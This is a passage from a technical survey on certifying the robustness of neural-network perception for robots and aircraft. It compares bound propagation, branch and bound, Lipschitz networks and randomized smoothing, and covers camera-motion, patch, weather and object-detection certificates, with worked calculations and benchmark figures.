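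| | Bound propagation | Branch and bound | Lipschitz network | Randomized smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guarantee | Deterministic, may leave queries undecided | Deterministic, settles every query given enough time | Deterministic, may leave queries undecided | Holds with a stated confidence, for the vote only |
| Usual norm | l-infinity | l-infinity | l2 | l2 |
| Training cost | An interval pass per image (about two ordinary passes), often plus an attack | The same, if the network is trained for certification | 8.9 to 17.8 minutes per ImageNet epoch on eight H100s | None with a ready-made classifier and denoiser |
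| Cost per certificate | 4 to 12 ms for small networks on an A100 | 49 to 123 s on average for one CIFAR-10 network | One pass | 200 to 390 s for an ImageNet image on 48 processor cores |
| Largest networks shown | Millions of neurons | Seven-layer convolutional networks, on full test sets | Two billion parameters | ImageNet classifiers with a diffusion model in front |
| Main source of lost accuracy | Loose bounds, and training that compensates for them | Timeouts, and training for easier proofs | Networks too limited to fit the data | Noise that hides the image |

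### Before deployment or on every frame

For a camera that takes 10 frames per second, randomized smoothing with 100,000 samples per frame would need one million network passes per second. A Lipschitz network would need 10, the same as an uncertified network.

An exact query that takes 100 seconds can only run offline. During that time, 1,000 new frames arrive. A thousand machines in parallel could keep up with the camera, but every answer would still be 100 seconds old. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second covers 7 kilometres in 100 seconds, which is longer than the whole approach in Bougacha and colleagues' operational design domain.

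Bound propagation at 4 to 12 milliseconds would fit between frames, but those timings are for images of at most 32 × 32 pixels on a data-centre GPU. The other timings above come from servers. A mobile robot usually carries a much smaller processor, so none of these timings shows that it could compute a certificate in time.

Smoothing can run live with fewer samples, but the largest radius it can certify is smaller. Suppose the robot's processor manages 2,000 passes per second, enough for 200 noisy copies of each frame at 10 frames per second. At σ = 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.001, the certified radius is 0.91 if all 200 copies get the same label, compared with 1.91 if all of 100,000 do. These counts exclude the samples used to pick the class.

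Offline certification can use labelled images and leaves more time to compute each certificate, but a smoothed classifier must still take a vote over noisy copies of every frame when the robot is running. With 100 copies per frame at 10 frames per second, it needs 1,000 forward passes per second. A network certified by bounds or by its Lipschitz constant needs one pass per frame.

Offline computation grows with the size of the test set. For the 110,000 or so images in Bougacha and colleagues' dataset, exact queries at 100 seconds each would take one machine 127 days, and smoothing at 390 seconds each would take about 16 months. The work is easy to split, so 100 machines could finish the exact queries in just over a day, but engineers would have to repeat them after retraining. According to Hu and colleagues, smoothing takes so much computation that most evaluations have been limited to 1,000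 images or fewer. With 1,000 images, a certified accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, which is as large as some published improvements.

### Why percentages don't compare across norms

Suppose all n = 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image change by one grey level. The l2 distance is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{150{,}528}}{255} \approx \frac{388}{255} \approx 1.52.$$

An l2 certificate therefore has to reach a radius of 1.52 to cover every l-infinity change of 1/255.

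For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is only 55.4, so an l2 ball of radius 111/255 contains the whole l-infinity ball of radius 2/255. That is close to the l2 radius of 108/255 that researchers often use for Lipschitz networks. The interval-trained CNN-7 has a certified accuracy of 66.0% at the l-infinity radius of 2/255, and the largest LipNeXt for CIFAR-10 has 55.8% at the l2 radius of 108/255. LipNeXt has certificates for somewhat fewer images, but they cover almost everything in the l-infinity ball and a lot more. They cover every change of up to 1.9 grey levels per value, and also a change of 108 levels in a single value. The l-infinity certificate guarantees only an l2 radius of 2/255. The comparison between the methods still isn't fair, because LipNeXt had 512 million parameters and synthetic training images.

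### When theory forces a trade-off

Certified networks usually have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones, and researchers often describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Whether the trade-off is unavoidable depends on the data.

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and any two images with different labels are at least 2r apart. Let d_A(x) and d_B(x) be the distances from x to the nearest image of each class, and define

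$$h(x) = \frac{d_B(x) - d_A(x)}{2}.$$

Moving x by a distance t changes each of the two distances by at most t, so h has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. On an image from A, d_A is 0 and d_B is at least 2r, so h is at least r. On an image from B, h is at most −r. The sign of h therefore classifies every image correctly with a certified radius of r. There is no trade-off here, but computing h requires knowing every image that could occur. The proof shows that a suitable function exists, but not that a network of a given size can learn it from limited data.

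Requiring a certified radius of r limits accuracy when images from different classes are less than 2r apart. For example, a distant runway might cover 10 × 10 pixels and be 20 grey levels brighter than the ground in all three colours. The images with and without the runway are then 1.36 apart in l2 distance. No classifier can label both correctly with a radius above 0.68, because the image halfway between them would need both labels. In l-infinity distance the same two images are 20 levels apart, so a radius of 2 levels causes no conflict. Requiring an l2 radius of 1 would therefore make some errors on distant runways unavoidable, whatever the network.

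A trade-off also arises when high accuracy depends on many weak features. Theorists have proved such trade-offs for artificial data. Suppose one strong feature equals +1 or −1 and matches the true class 95% of the time. Suppose there are also 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of +0.03 for class A and −0.03 for class B, and independent noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging them reduces the noise to 0.01, so the sign of the average is correct 99.87% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can make the weak features of class A look exactly like those of class B without changing the strong feature's sign.

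Now take any classifier with 99% clean accuracy. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of images, and the classifier can make errors on at most a fifth of these. On the rest, its answer must agree with the weak features against the strong one. After the attack, the two kinds of feature conflict on the 95% of images where the strong feature is right. The classifier still sides with the weak features on at least four fifths of them, so it is right on at most 19% of all images. (On the other 5%, all the features now indicate the wrong class, and answering correctly there would cost even more clean accuracy.) In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p ≥ 1/2 and the clean error is δ,

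$$\text{accuracy under attack} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack. The bound holds even with unlimited data and computation, but it assumes that the strong feature is imperfect and that the attack is large enough to reverse the weak ones. It doesn't show that photographs have this structure.

### Losses that theory doesn't require

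Some of the measured losses in certified accuracy come from the bounds used for certification. Chiu and colleagues certified between 0.5% and 49% of images on the same network depending on the method, and the difference was due entirely to the bounds.

Small models also account for part of the shortfall in accuracy. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters on Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 42.5% to 45.5% and certified accuracy at 108/255 rose from 15.2% to 18.0%. Because both rose, the smaller network had not already reached a limit set by the images. The synthetic CIFAR-10 images discussed earlier also raised both measures, which indicates that those networks were limited by too little data.

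At a fixed model size and with fixed data, engineers still have to choose between higher clean accuracy and higher certified accuracy at larger radii. On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt has 16 points less clean accuracy when trained for a radius of 1 than when trained for 36/255. On CIFAR-10, an older Lipschitz design called AOL has a certified accuracy of 49.0% at 108/255, three points above the best LipNeXt trained without extra images, but its clean accuracy is about ten points lower, at 71.6%. Larger models and more data improve this tradeoff, and the results so far don't show where the improvement will stop.

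### Reusing proofs for similar inputs

Verification often involves many similar queries. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) showed that proofs for related inputs can share some of their steps. The verifier first builds a template, which is a box of values at a middle layer from which the remaining layers provably give the right label. If the bounds for a new query fit inside the box, the query is proven and the verifier can stop there. In a seven-layer network, a template after layer 2 that covers 80% of queries saves at most 0.8 × 5/7, or 57%, of the work, minus the work of building and checking templates.

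Das and colleagues tested templates on a disturbance that changes any three pixels to any values. A 28 × 28-pixel digit image has about 80 million sets of three pixels. Verifiers can cover many sets at once by letting a larger group of pixels vary, but an image can still require tens of thousands of queries. An existing scheme that always places templates at layers 2 and 3 ran up to 1.91 times as fast as ordinary verification on some networks and up to 14% slower on others. The new method, FastCert, first tries 200 queries, then chooses which layers get templates or switches templates off. It was up to 2.1 times as fast as ordinary verification and at worst 4% slower.

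Templates fail when similar queries leave different neurons undecided. A box that covers all the queries must leave all those neurons undecided, and the bounds may then be too loose to prove anything. On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, no query fitted a template. Templates generally worked better on networks trained for certification, so this training can also reduce the computation needed for later proofs.

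Exact verifiers can save time by reusing combinations of ReLU states that they have already ruled out. Branch and bound assumes that certain ReLUs are on and others off, and it often finds that no harmful input fits a particular combination. A combination ruled out for a large ball is also ruled out for every smaller ball around the same image. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) stored these combinations while searching for the exact robustness radius of digit images. The average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, a 1.35-fold speedup, and the number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. For queries about a spacecraft docking controller, the speedup was 1.92-fold. The method can't carry results from one video frame to the next, because neither frame's ball normally lies inside the other's.

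*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) addresses input sets that change over time. In a robotics task with 100 consecutive time steps, its techniques cut verification time to about a third and then to a tenth. The network had only four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, which is tiny compared with networks that process camera images.

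### Recertifying an updated network

Engineers often round or remove a network's weights so that it runs faster on a robot, but the old certificate doesn't automatically cover the modified network. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) reuse the case splits that worked for the original network and drop those that helped little. The verifier recomputes the bounds for every remaining case, so an outdated split can slow verification but can't produce a false proof. The average speedup was 2.4 times for digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers and 3.8 times for ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

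For smoothing, Ugare and colleagues run the old and new networks on the same noisy copies and count how often they disagree. If the old network gives the top class with probability at least p, and the two disagree with probability at most ζ, the new certified radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p - \zeta).$$

With σ = 1, p = 0.90 and ζ = 0.006, the radius falls only from 1.28 to 1.25. The method saves samples because small probabilities take fewer samples to estimate within a fixed margin of error. In the paper's example, estimating a probability of 5% to within half a percentage point takes 41,500 samples, while a probability of 50% takes 216,900. The certificate relies on two estimates, and either can fail, so their failure probabilities add up.

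The method recertified networks rounded to 8 bits up to 4.1 times as fast as starting again on CIFAR-10, but only 1.24 to 1.33 times as fast in the two ImageNet runs described above. After 20% of the weights were removed, the ImageNet network's predictions differed from the original's more often, and the method was no faster than starting again and up to 13% slower.

### Stopping the sampling early

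*Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) argues that far fewer than 100,000 samples are enough if a slightly smaller radius is acceptable. The earlier comparison partly supports this, since using 1,000 samples instead of 100,000 reduced the radius by 14% when 99% of the votes agreed, but by 36% when all of them did. With only 100 samples, certified accuracy in *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) quickly dropped to zero as the radius grew, because even a unanimous vote can't certify a radius above about 1.5σ at a failure probability of 0.001.

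The number of samples needed depends on the image and the required radius. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proposes confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously. The procedure can then check the votes after any number of samples and stop once the required radius is proven, without increasing the failure probability. Most of the saving comes from easy images. An image close to the threshold may still need many thousands of samples, so a live system also needs a limit on the number of samples.

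## Can certificates cover camera motion and other physical changes?

Much of the change in a robot's images comes from the movement of its own camera, and pixel balls are a poor model of that movement. For example, in a 32 × 32 greyscale image of a runway, the ground might have a grey level of 50 and the paint a level of 200. Rotating the image by 5° moves a point at the middle of one side by 16 × 0.087, or 1.4 pixels, which is enough to change a pixel there from ground to paint. An l-infinity ball that contains the rotated image can therefore need a radius of 150/255. That ball also contains every image whose grey levels all lie between 50 and 200, including a uniform grey image and an image of bare ground. No useful classifier outputs "runway" for all of these, so failing to certify the ball gives no information about whether the classifier is robust to rotation.

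The ball contains more than 10^2231 images that the camera could record. The rotation varies only one number, the angle, and produces at most about a million images, because each of the 1,024 pixels changes its grey level fewer than 1,000 times as the angle goes from 0° to 5°.

### Is it still worth certifying pixel balls?

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, discuss the objection that the pixel ball is both too weak and too strong as a model of an attacker. It is too weak because it allows only tiny changes, while a real attacker can put a sticker on a stop sign. It also lets the attacker change each pixel separately, which is too strong because it requires complete control over the network's input.

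They reply that pixel robustness is a minimum requirement. If a change too small for a person to see alters the label, the network must be relying on something unrelated to the object. They also point out that the methods apply to other disturbances, since the ball can be put around the rotation angle instead of the image. Several studies they cite found that pixel robustness also improved robustness to other changes. They doubt that anyone can certify robustness to every change that leaves an image looking the same to a person, because no one has formally defined those changes. A second network could judge the similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

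The strongest argument is that the work carries over to other disturbances, but this is more a reason to value the mathematics than the pixel ball. Whether pixel robustness helps against other disturbances has to be checked for each one, and the camera motion results discussed below give some reason to doubt it.

Mangal and colleagues also answer the earlier warning that an altered image can have a certificate. If an attacker has changed an image by at most ε, and the network has a certificate of radius ε at the altered image, then the original lies inside the certified ball. The network must therefore give both images the same label, so the attack has failed. The warning still applies to attacks larger than ε.

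### From an angle to bounds on pixels

To certify a rotation, a verifier needs to know how each pixel depends on the angle θ. It works backwards from the rotated image. For the pixel at position (i, j), the inverse rotation gives the point (u, v) in the original image that ends up there. This point usually falls between pixels, so the software mixes the four nearest values p:

$$I(u,v) = \sum_{k,l} p_{k,l}\,\max(0,\,1-|u-k|)\,\max(0,\,1-|v-l|).$$

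At (10.3, 7.6), for example, the pixel at (10, 8) has a weight of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the other three weights add up to 0.58. As θ changes, (u, v) moves along an arc, and the interpolated value follows a curve with a kink wherever the arc crosses into a new group of four neighbours.

Some early methods bounded each operation in this calculation separately (the sine, the cosine, the maximum), and the slack added up. DeepG, which Balunovic and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats the whole curve as one function and encloses it between two straight lines in θ. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how it finds the lower line:

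1. Compute the pixel's value at a number of sample angles, and find the line that stays below all the samples with the smallest average gap. The curve may still dip below this line between samples.
2. Compute a Lipschitz constant L for the gap between the curve and the line.
3. Cut the range of angles into N pieces of equal width and compute the gap at the middle of each. Within a piece of width w, the gap can't be smaller than its middle value minus Lw/2. If the smallest of these bounds is negative, lower the line by that amount.

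Suppose the range is 2°, N is 100 and L is 0.3 per degree. Each piece is 0.02° wide, so Lw/2 is 0.003, which is less than one grey level. If the smallest gap at any midpoint is −0.002, lowering the line by 0.005 makes it a proven bound for every angle in the range. (DeepG itself starts with a few pieces and keeps splitting the one with the lowest bound. The version with equal pieces is Super-DeepG, described below.)

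The number of pieces depends on the size of the image. A pixel 16 positions from the centre of rotation moves by 0.28 pixels per degree, while one 500 positions away moves by 8.7. The farther pixel's curve is steeper and has more kinks, so L is larger.

The linear bounds on all pixels depend on the same rotation angle θ, so they rule out many combinations of pixel values that a separate interval for each pixel would allow. Linear bound propagation can then treat the rotation as an extra first layer whose only input is θ.

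### Faster bounds since DeepG

A single line fits poorly when a pixel's value curves strongly as the angle changes. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses several lines on each side, so the lower bound at each angle is the highest of the lower lines. These bounds are tighter, but verification then requires a mixed-integer solver, which searches over the on and off states of the ReLUs and scales badly to large networks.

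Super-DeepG, the method in the 2026 paper, keeps DeepG's two lines but finds them with less computation. DeepG runs a linear-programming solver for every pixel. Super-DeepG instead uses the fact that the best lower line must touch at least one sample, since otherwise raising it would reduce the average gap. For each sample, it uses a short formula to calculate the best slope for a line through that sample, then keeps the best of these lines. The correction in the third step takes one pass over equal pieces. A GPU can do both the line fitting and the correction for all pixels in parallel.

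The next table shows results for rotations of up to 30° in either direction on 100 MNIST digits. Each method divides the 60° range into intervals, tries to certify each one, and counts an image as certified only if every interval succeeds.

| Method | Interval | Images certified | Time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepG | 6° | 86% | 48.4 s |
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 86% | 1.14 s |
| Piecewise-linear bounds | 6° | 91% | 28.3 s |
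| DeepG | 1° | 98% | 211 s |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98% | 0.40 s |

With 1° intervals, the method certified the largest possible share of these digits, the 98% that the network labels correctly without rotation. The narrow intervals compensated for the cruder lines, and Super-DeepG ran faster because it needed far fewer pieces within each interval.

The table's last two rows show the paper's advertised 526-fold speedup. Part of it comes from hardware, because Super-DeepG ran on a V100 GPU and DeepG on a 20-core processor. The row for piecewise-linear bounds repeats published figures from another machine. On CIFAR-10, for rotations of up to 10°, both DeepG and Super-DeepG certified 65% of images, but DeepG took 2,390 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 7.6. Reducing the number of sample angles to ten cut Super-DeepG's time to 1.9 seconds without losing any certificates.

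The older tool FGV uses plain intervals for the pixels and relies on extremely fine splitting. It works well on networks trained for it. On one such CIFAR-10 network, FGV and Super-DeepG each certified 63% of images in about a second per image, and on digits FGV was about 85 times as fast as Super-DeepG. But on the CIFAR-10 network without such training, FGV never certified more than 23%, even with intervals of two millionths of a degree and 443 seconds per image. Splitting shrinks the pixel intervals, but an ordinary network widens them again layer by layer.

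Super-DeepG certified 18 of 100 Tiny ImageNet images for rotations of up to 5° in either direction, using a network with no geometric training. It split the rotation range into 500 intervals of 0.02° and took 3.7 seconds per image. Splitting takes far more computation when several things change together. Ten intervals for each of a camera's six degrees of freedom would make a million cases per image.

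All these certificates cover rotations of a recorded image. A camera that rolls by 5° takes a new image, with new sensor noise and without the blur that interpolation adds. The new image also shows parts of the scene that were outside the first frame, which software rotating the recorded image has to fill in, for example with black corners. A certificate for the robot therefore needs an extra allowance for these differences, which the geometric bounds don't include.

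### A camera that moves in three dimensions

If a camera moves sideways or turns to one side, the perspective changes, and no flat rotation, shift or scaling of the image reproduces that exactly. Durand and colleagues extended the line-based method to this case. They assume that the scene is mostly a flat surface with nothing in front of it, such as a road sign, a road marking or a runway. They also assume that the lens distortion is known and already corrected. Two views of the plane are then related by the 3 × 3 matrix

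$$H = K\left(R - \frac{1}{d}\,t\,n^{\top}\right)K^{-1},$$

where R and t are the camera's rotation and translation, n is the direction perpendicular to the plane, d is the plane's distance in the matching sign convention, and K contains the focal length f and the image centre (x_c, y_c).

For a yaw (a turn to the left or right) by an angle ψ, the pixel at (u, v) takes its value from the point

$$u_0 = x_c + f\,\frac{f\sin\psi + (u-x_c)\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi - (u-x_c)\sin\psi}, \qquad v_0 = y_c + \frac{f\,(v-y_c)}{f\cos\psi - (u-x_c)\sin\psi}.$$

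If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels turns by 1°, the source point for the pixel at the centre of the image lies 17.5 pixels away. For a pixel 500 pixels to the side of the centre, it lies 22 pixels away, so the picture stretches as well as shifts. If that pixel is also 300 pixels below the centre, its source is nearly 3 pixels further down.

The division could make the method fail, because the source point goes to infinity where the denominator is zero, so no Lipschitz constant exists there. In the cases Durand and colleagues examined, the denominator reached zero only for turns of at least 72°, far outside the range they certified. They derived the steepest possible slope of the mapping for each kind of motion, then sampled, fitted and corrected the lines as before.

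Their software also improves on the earlier piecewise-linear method, mostly in speed. The older method supports only affine changes (flat rotations, shifts, scaling and shearing), so they compared the two on flat rotations of CIFAR-10 images. The average time for computing the bounds fell 89% for a 5° rotation, from 910 to 99 seconds, and 40% for a 20° rotation, from 891 to 531 seconds. The area enclosed by the bounds shrank by about 1% at 5° and 7% at 20°.

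The next table gives the share of images certified for networks from the verification competition. Durand and colleagues used 100 images from each dataset and changed one parameter at a time. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roll, 0° to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0° to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0° to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
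| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |
| Timeouts, all movements | 0 | 2 | 178 |

Under the assumptions used here, roll is an ordinary image rotation and sideways movement is a simple shear. Engineers often include such changes in training, which may explain the higher figures for these two motions. Some of these networks were adversarially trained against pixel changes, yet few of their images have certificates for pitch or yaw, which is reason to doubt that pixel robustness helps against camera motion.

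Durand and colleagues may go too far in interpreting the low percentages as weaknesses of the networks. Their verifier, Venus, is complete for the set of images between the lines, but a counterexample in that set may not match the view from any camera position. The traffic-sign result is even less certain because 178 queries timed out, which is 30% of the total if all 100 images went through all six movements. The verification step averaged about an hour and a half.

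They also certified each range without splitting it into smaller ones. On MNIST, the share certified for yaw fell from 76% for a range of 1° to 25% for 5° and to zero for 10°. Super-DeepG's results on flat rotations suggest that splitting the range would recover some of this loss, and Durand and colleagues mention splitting as the usual remedy. The researchers also had to pick a plausible focal length, because digits and small photographs come without camera data, so the size of the disturbances is partly their choice.

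The runway classifier mentioned at the start had certificates for 16% of test images under camera movements of 10 cm and for 1% under rotations of 1°. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, moving the camera 10 cm sideways shifts a point 1 km away by 0.1 pixels, while a 1° turn shifts every point by at least 17 pixels, so the low figure for rotation is unsurprising. The 16% is more troubling because most of the scene hardly shifts, although ground close to the aircraft shifts more. Loose bounds may explain part of that result.

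The flat-scene assumption is reasonable for a distant runway, but it fails for a robot moving among shelves. With the same focal length, a 10 cm sideways movement shifts a box 1 m away by 100 pixels and one 2 m away by 50, and no single plane can reproduce both shifts. Pure rotations don't need the assumption, because turning a camera about its optical centre causes no parallax (the shift of near objects against far ones).

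### Voting over rotations and camera poses

Randomized smoothing can use random rotations instead of pixel noise. The classifier rotates the image by many random angles with standard deviation σ and takes a vote. If rotating by α and then by β is the same as rotating by α + β, the earlier proof still applies and the certified radius is in degrees. With σ = 10° and 97.7% of the votes for one of two classes, the certificate covers every rotation of less than 20°. Because the noise has only one dimension, the radius doesn't shrink by the √n factor that makes pixel certificates so small for large images.

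Recorded images don't quite meet the condition, because interpolation blurs the picture each time it is rotated. Rotating twice by 5° therefore gives a blurrier image than rotating once by 10°. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) offers three defences that bound this error in different ways. Their guarantees are heuristic, valid for the distribution of images, or valid for the individual image. A proof for a particular frame requires the last kind, which comes from statistical error bounds or from computing the inverse of the transformation while the system runs.

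*TSS* (2020) separates transformations that combine exactly, which it calls resolvable, from those that don't. Shifting an image by whole pixels is resolvable if the software fills the gap with reflected image content, but not if it fills it with black. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) extends smoothing to more complicated changes. It reports lower certified accuracy for pixelation and most kinds of blur than for resolvable changes.

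For a moving camera, one can randomize the pose itself. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, place a virtual camera in a dense, coloured 3D point cloud of the scene, move it at random, render an image from each pose and take a vote. If the top two classes have probabilities of at least p and at most q, the label holds for every movement with

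$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{\theta}{\sigma_\theta}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{t_x}{\sigma_x}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{t_y}{\sigma_y}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{t_z}{\sigma_z}\right)^2} < \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(q)}{2}.$$

Here t_x, t_y and t_z are the camera's shifts and θ is its rotation about a fixed axis. The axis has to be fixed because rotations about different axes can't be combined by adding their angles. The formula allows combined movements, but the experiments varied one parameter at a time.

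### MetaRoom, large movements and tiny ones

The test scenes come from MetaRoom, a dataset that the same group built in a robot simulator. It has 20 common indoor objects, each on a small table in an otherwise empty 3 × 3 metre room. It also includes the point cloud of the whole room and the exact camera poses. The 120 test images show each object from six directions at a distance of 2.8 metres.

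After smoothing, a 50-layer network classified 86.7% of undisturbed images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 81.7% for camera movements of up to 10 cm towards or away from the object. In a search over 100 camera positions per image, 82.5% of images were classified correctly at every position. The certificate is therefore very tight, because the search result and the certified accuracy differ by only one of the 120 images. Without training on randomly moved views, certified accuracy was 55.8%. For camera roll of up to 7°, certified accuracy was above 80%. Each certificate has 99% confidence and uses 1,000 random poses per image.

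The point cloud makes this certificate difficult to use in practice. The certificate applies to the vote, so the robot needs views from around its current position every time it classifies something. It can physically move its camera, which takes time, or render the views from a complete map if it knows its position in that map. If it renders them, the guarantee assumes that the map is accurate and that nothing in the room has moved since the map was made. The certificate would not cover a person walking past or a lamp being switched off.

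*Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2024) reduces the amount of rendering required. Its method adds noise to the pixels instead of the camera pose and divides the range of camera motion into a grid. If neighbouring grid positions give sufficiently similar images, pixel certificates can cover all the positions in between. The method reached about 80% certified accuracy with 30% of the rendered frames. One variant needs only a point cloud from a single frame, which a robot with a depth camera could more plausibly supply.

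The deterministic approach came from the same line of work. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023) argues that probabilistic certificates can be false, and instead bounds each pixel in MetaRoom images by linear functions of the camera's movement. Any standard verifier can then check the network. The paper claims a computational advantage over smoothing only for small movements.

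According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark version in the verification competition uses images of 32 × 56 pixels and convolutional networks with four or six layers, and some of its perturbations are only 10⁻⁵ metres or 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ degrees. The distance is a hundredth of a millimetre, or one ten-thousandth of the 10 cm in the smoothing experiments. The rotation is 28,000 times smaller than 7°. If the focal length is roughly the width of the image, this rotation shifts the image by about 0.0002 pixels.

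Such a movement matters in this benchmark mainly because the renderer gives each pixel the colour of the nearest point of the cloud that falls inside it, so the colour can jump when a point crosses the pixel's border. A shift of 0.0002 pixels is far less than the vibration of any moving robot. A tool that solves these queries proves a property of a renderer and a small network, and that result can't substitute for the 81.7% above. Smoothing handles movements that matter in practice, but its guarantee is statistical and it requires thousands of rendered views.

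### Stickers and other patches

A sticker on a road sign lets an attacker control every pixel in a small region of the image and none outside it. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a patch of 32 × 32 pixels has 193² = 37,249 possible positions, and at each position its 1,024 pixels can take any value. Bounds on the network's output over all these patches tend to be loose unless the network was trained for this. Two voting arguments do not require bounding the network.

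In derandomized smoothing, the classifier labels many narrow strips of the image separately and takes a vote. Suppose an image has 224 columns, with a 19-pixel-wide strip starting at each one and wrapping around at the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips. Each of these can switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two, so the label is safe if the winner leads by more than 100 votes. If the vote is 170 to 54, for example, the winner still leads 120 to 104 after the worst possible patch. The proof is deterministic because the classifier checks every strip instead of a random sample.

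This works poorly for small objects. A distant runway that is 10 pixels wide appears in only 28 of the 224 strips, so the vote would go to "no runway" even without an attack.

The other argument uses masks. With 36 square masks of 64 × 64 pixels, arranged in an overlapping grid, at least one mask fully covers any patch of up to 32 × 32 pixels. The classifier labels the image under each mask in turn:

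1. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority and add every other mask to it. If the label stays the same under all these pairs, return it.
3. If no such mask exists, return the majority label.

If the network labels the clean image correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks, no allowed patch can cause a wrong answer. The mask that covers the patch gives the correct label, and still does with any second mask added. If another mask gives a wrong label, the label becomes correct when the covering mask is added, so the wrong label can't pass the second step. Checking the condition takes 36 + 630 = 666 network runs per image. However, the masks hide more than the patch does, and an obstacle smaller than 64 pixels can disappear behind one. The condition then fails and there is no certificate.

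Both arguments assume a single patch of known maximum size, measured in pixels. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sticker 20 cm wide covers 20 pixels from 10 metres away and 40 pixels from 5 metres. The 32-pixel guarantee would stop covering this sticker once the camera came closer than 6.25 metres. A real scene can also contain two stickers, and a lamp or a puddle can reflect light well beyond a sticker's edge.

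### Weather and lighting

Some lighting changes have a simple formula. If the whole image becomes brighter or gains contrast, each pixel value x becomes ax + b, and the verifier needs intervals only for a and b. Shadows, glare, rain and fog have no formula this simple that fits every scene.

One can instead train a generative model on pictures of such conditions. Let G(x, z) be a network that redraws the image x according to a short list of numbers z, its latent code. The code z = 0 might reproduce the original, and larger values might add more fog. The specification then becomes

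$$f\big(G(x,z)\big) \text{ gives the correct label for every } z \text{ with } \|z\| \le r.$$

G and f together form one longer network with few inputs, so the usual verifiers apply, although the layers of G loosen the bounds further. Durand and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Hanspal and Lomuscio that works with the latent space more directly, by attaching an encoding stage to the network and verifying the specification there. They consider the method very efficient, but object that it changes the network and does not use exact geometry where a formula exists.

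The weak point is G, because the certificate covers only the fog that G can generate within the radius r, and real fog may look different. The set can also be too large if some codes erase the runway and the ground around it, in which case "runway" is no longer the correct label. Mangal and colleagues' objection to using networks to judge similarity also applies, because a learned model determines which images count as the same scene.

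An engineer can test G by taking pairs of photographs of the same place in clear and foggy weather, then searching for a code that makes G turn the clear photograph into the foggy one. If codes inside the ball reproduce most of the foggy photographs closely, the engineer has some reason to trust the specification. The proof about z is exact, but its link to real weather is statistical and holds only for conditions like those in the test photographs.

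## What can be certified for detection, segmentation, pose and lidar?

Most of the certificates so far protect only a label. A delivery robot also needs an obstacle's position, and a network can estimate that position poorly even when the label stays correct. Each perception task therefore needs its own specification, which has to hold for every input in the perturbation set.

| Task | Typical specification |
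| --- | --- |
| Detection | Some box has the right class and overlaps the true box by at least a threshold t |
| Segmentation (a label for every pixel) | Chosen pixels keep their labels, or at most a stated share of them change |
| Pose estimation | Position error and rotation error both stay below their limits |
| Lidar detection | As for detection, with boxes in three dimensions |

### How far can a box move?

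The usual measure of overlap between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap.

Suppose the true box is 40 × 40 pixels, and a verifier has proven that each of the four predicted coordinates stays within 2 pixels of the true value. The worst case is the box that shrinks on every side:

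$$\text{IoU} = \frac{36 \times 36}{40 \times 40} = 0.81.$$

If a 40 × 40 pixel box grows by 2 pixels on every side, its IoU with the original box is 1600/1936, or 0.83. If it instead shifts by 2 pixels both horizontally and vertically, the IoU is 0.82. For a 10 × 10 box, moving each edge by 2 pixels can lower the IoU to 0.36, so distant objects, which appear smaller, are much harder to certify.

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of getting from coordinate bounds to an IoU bound. The simpler one applies interval arithmetic to each step of the formula. In the example, the shared area lies between 1,296 and 1,600 and the predicted box's area between 1,296 and 1,936, so the lower bound on IoU is 1,296/(1,600 + 1,936 − 1,296), or about 0.58. This calculation uses the smallest box for the shared area and the largest for the total area, although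 no single box is both.

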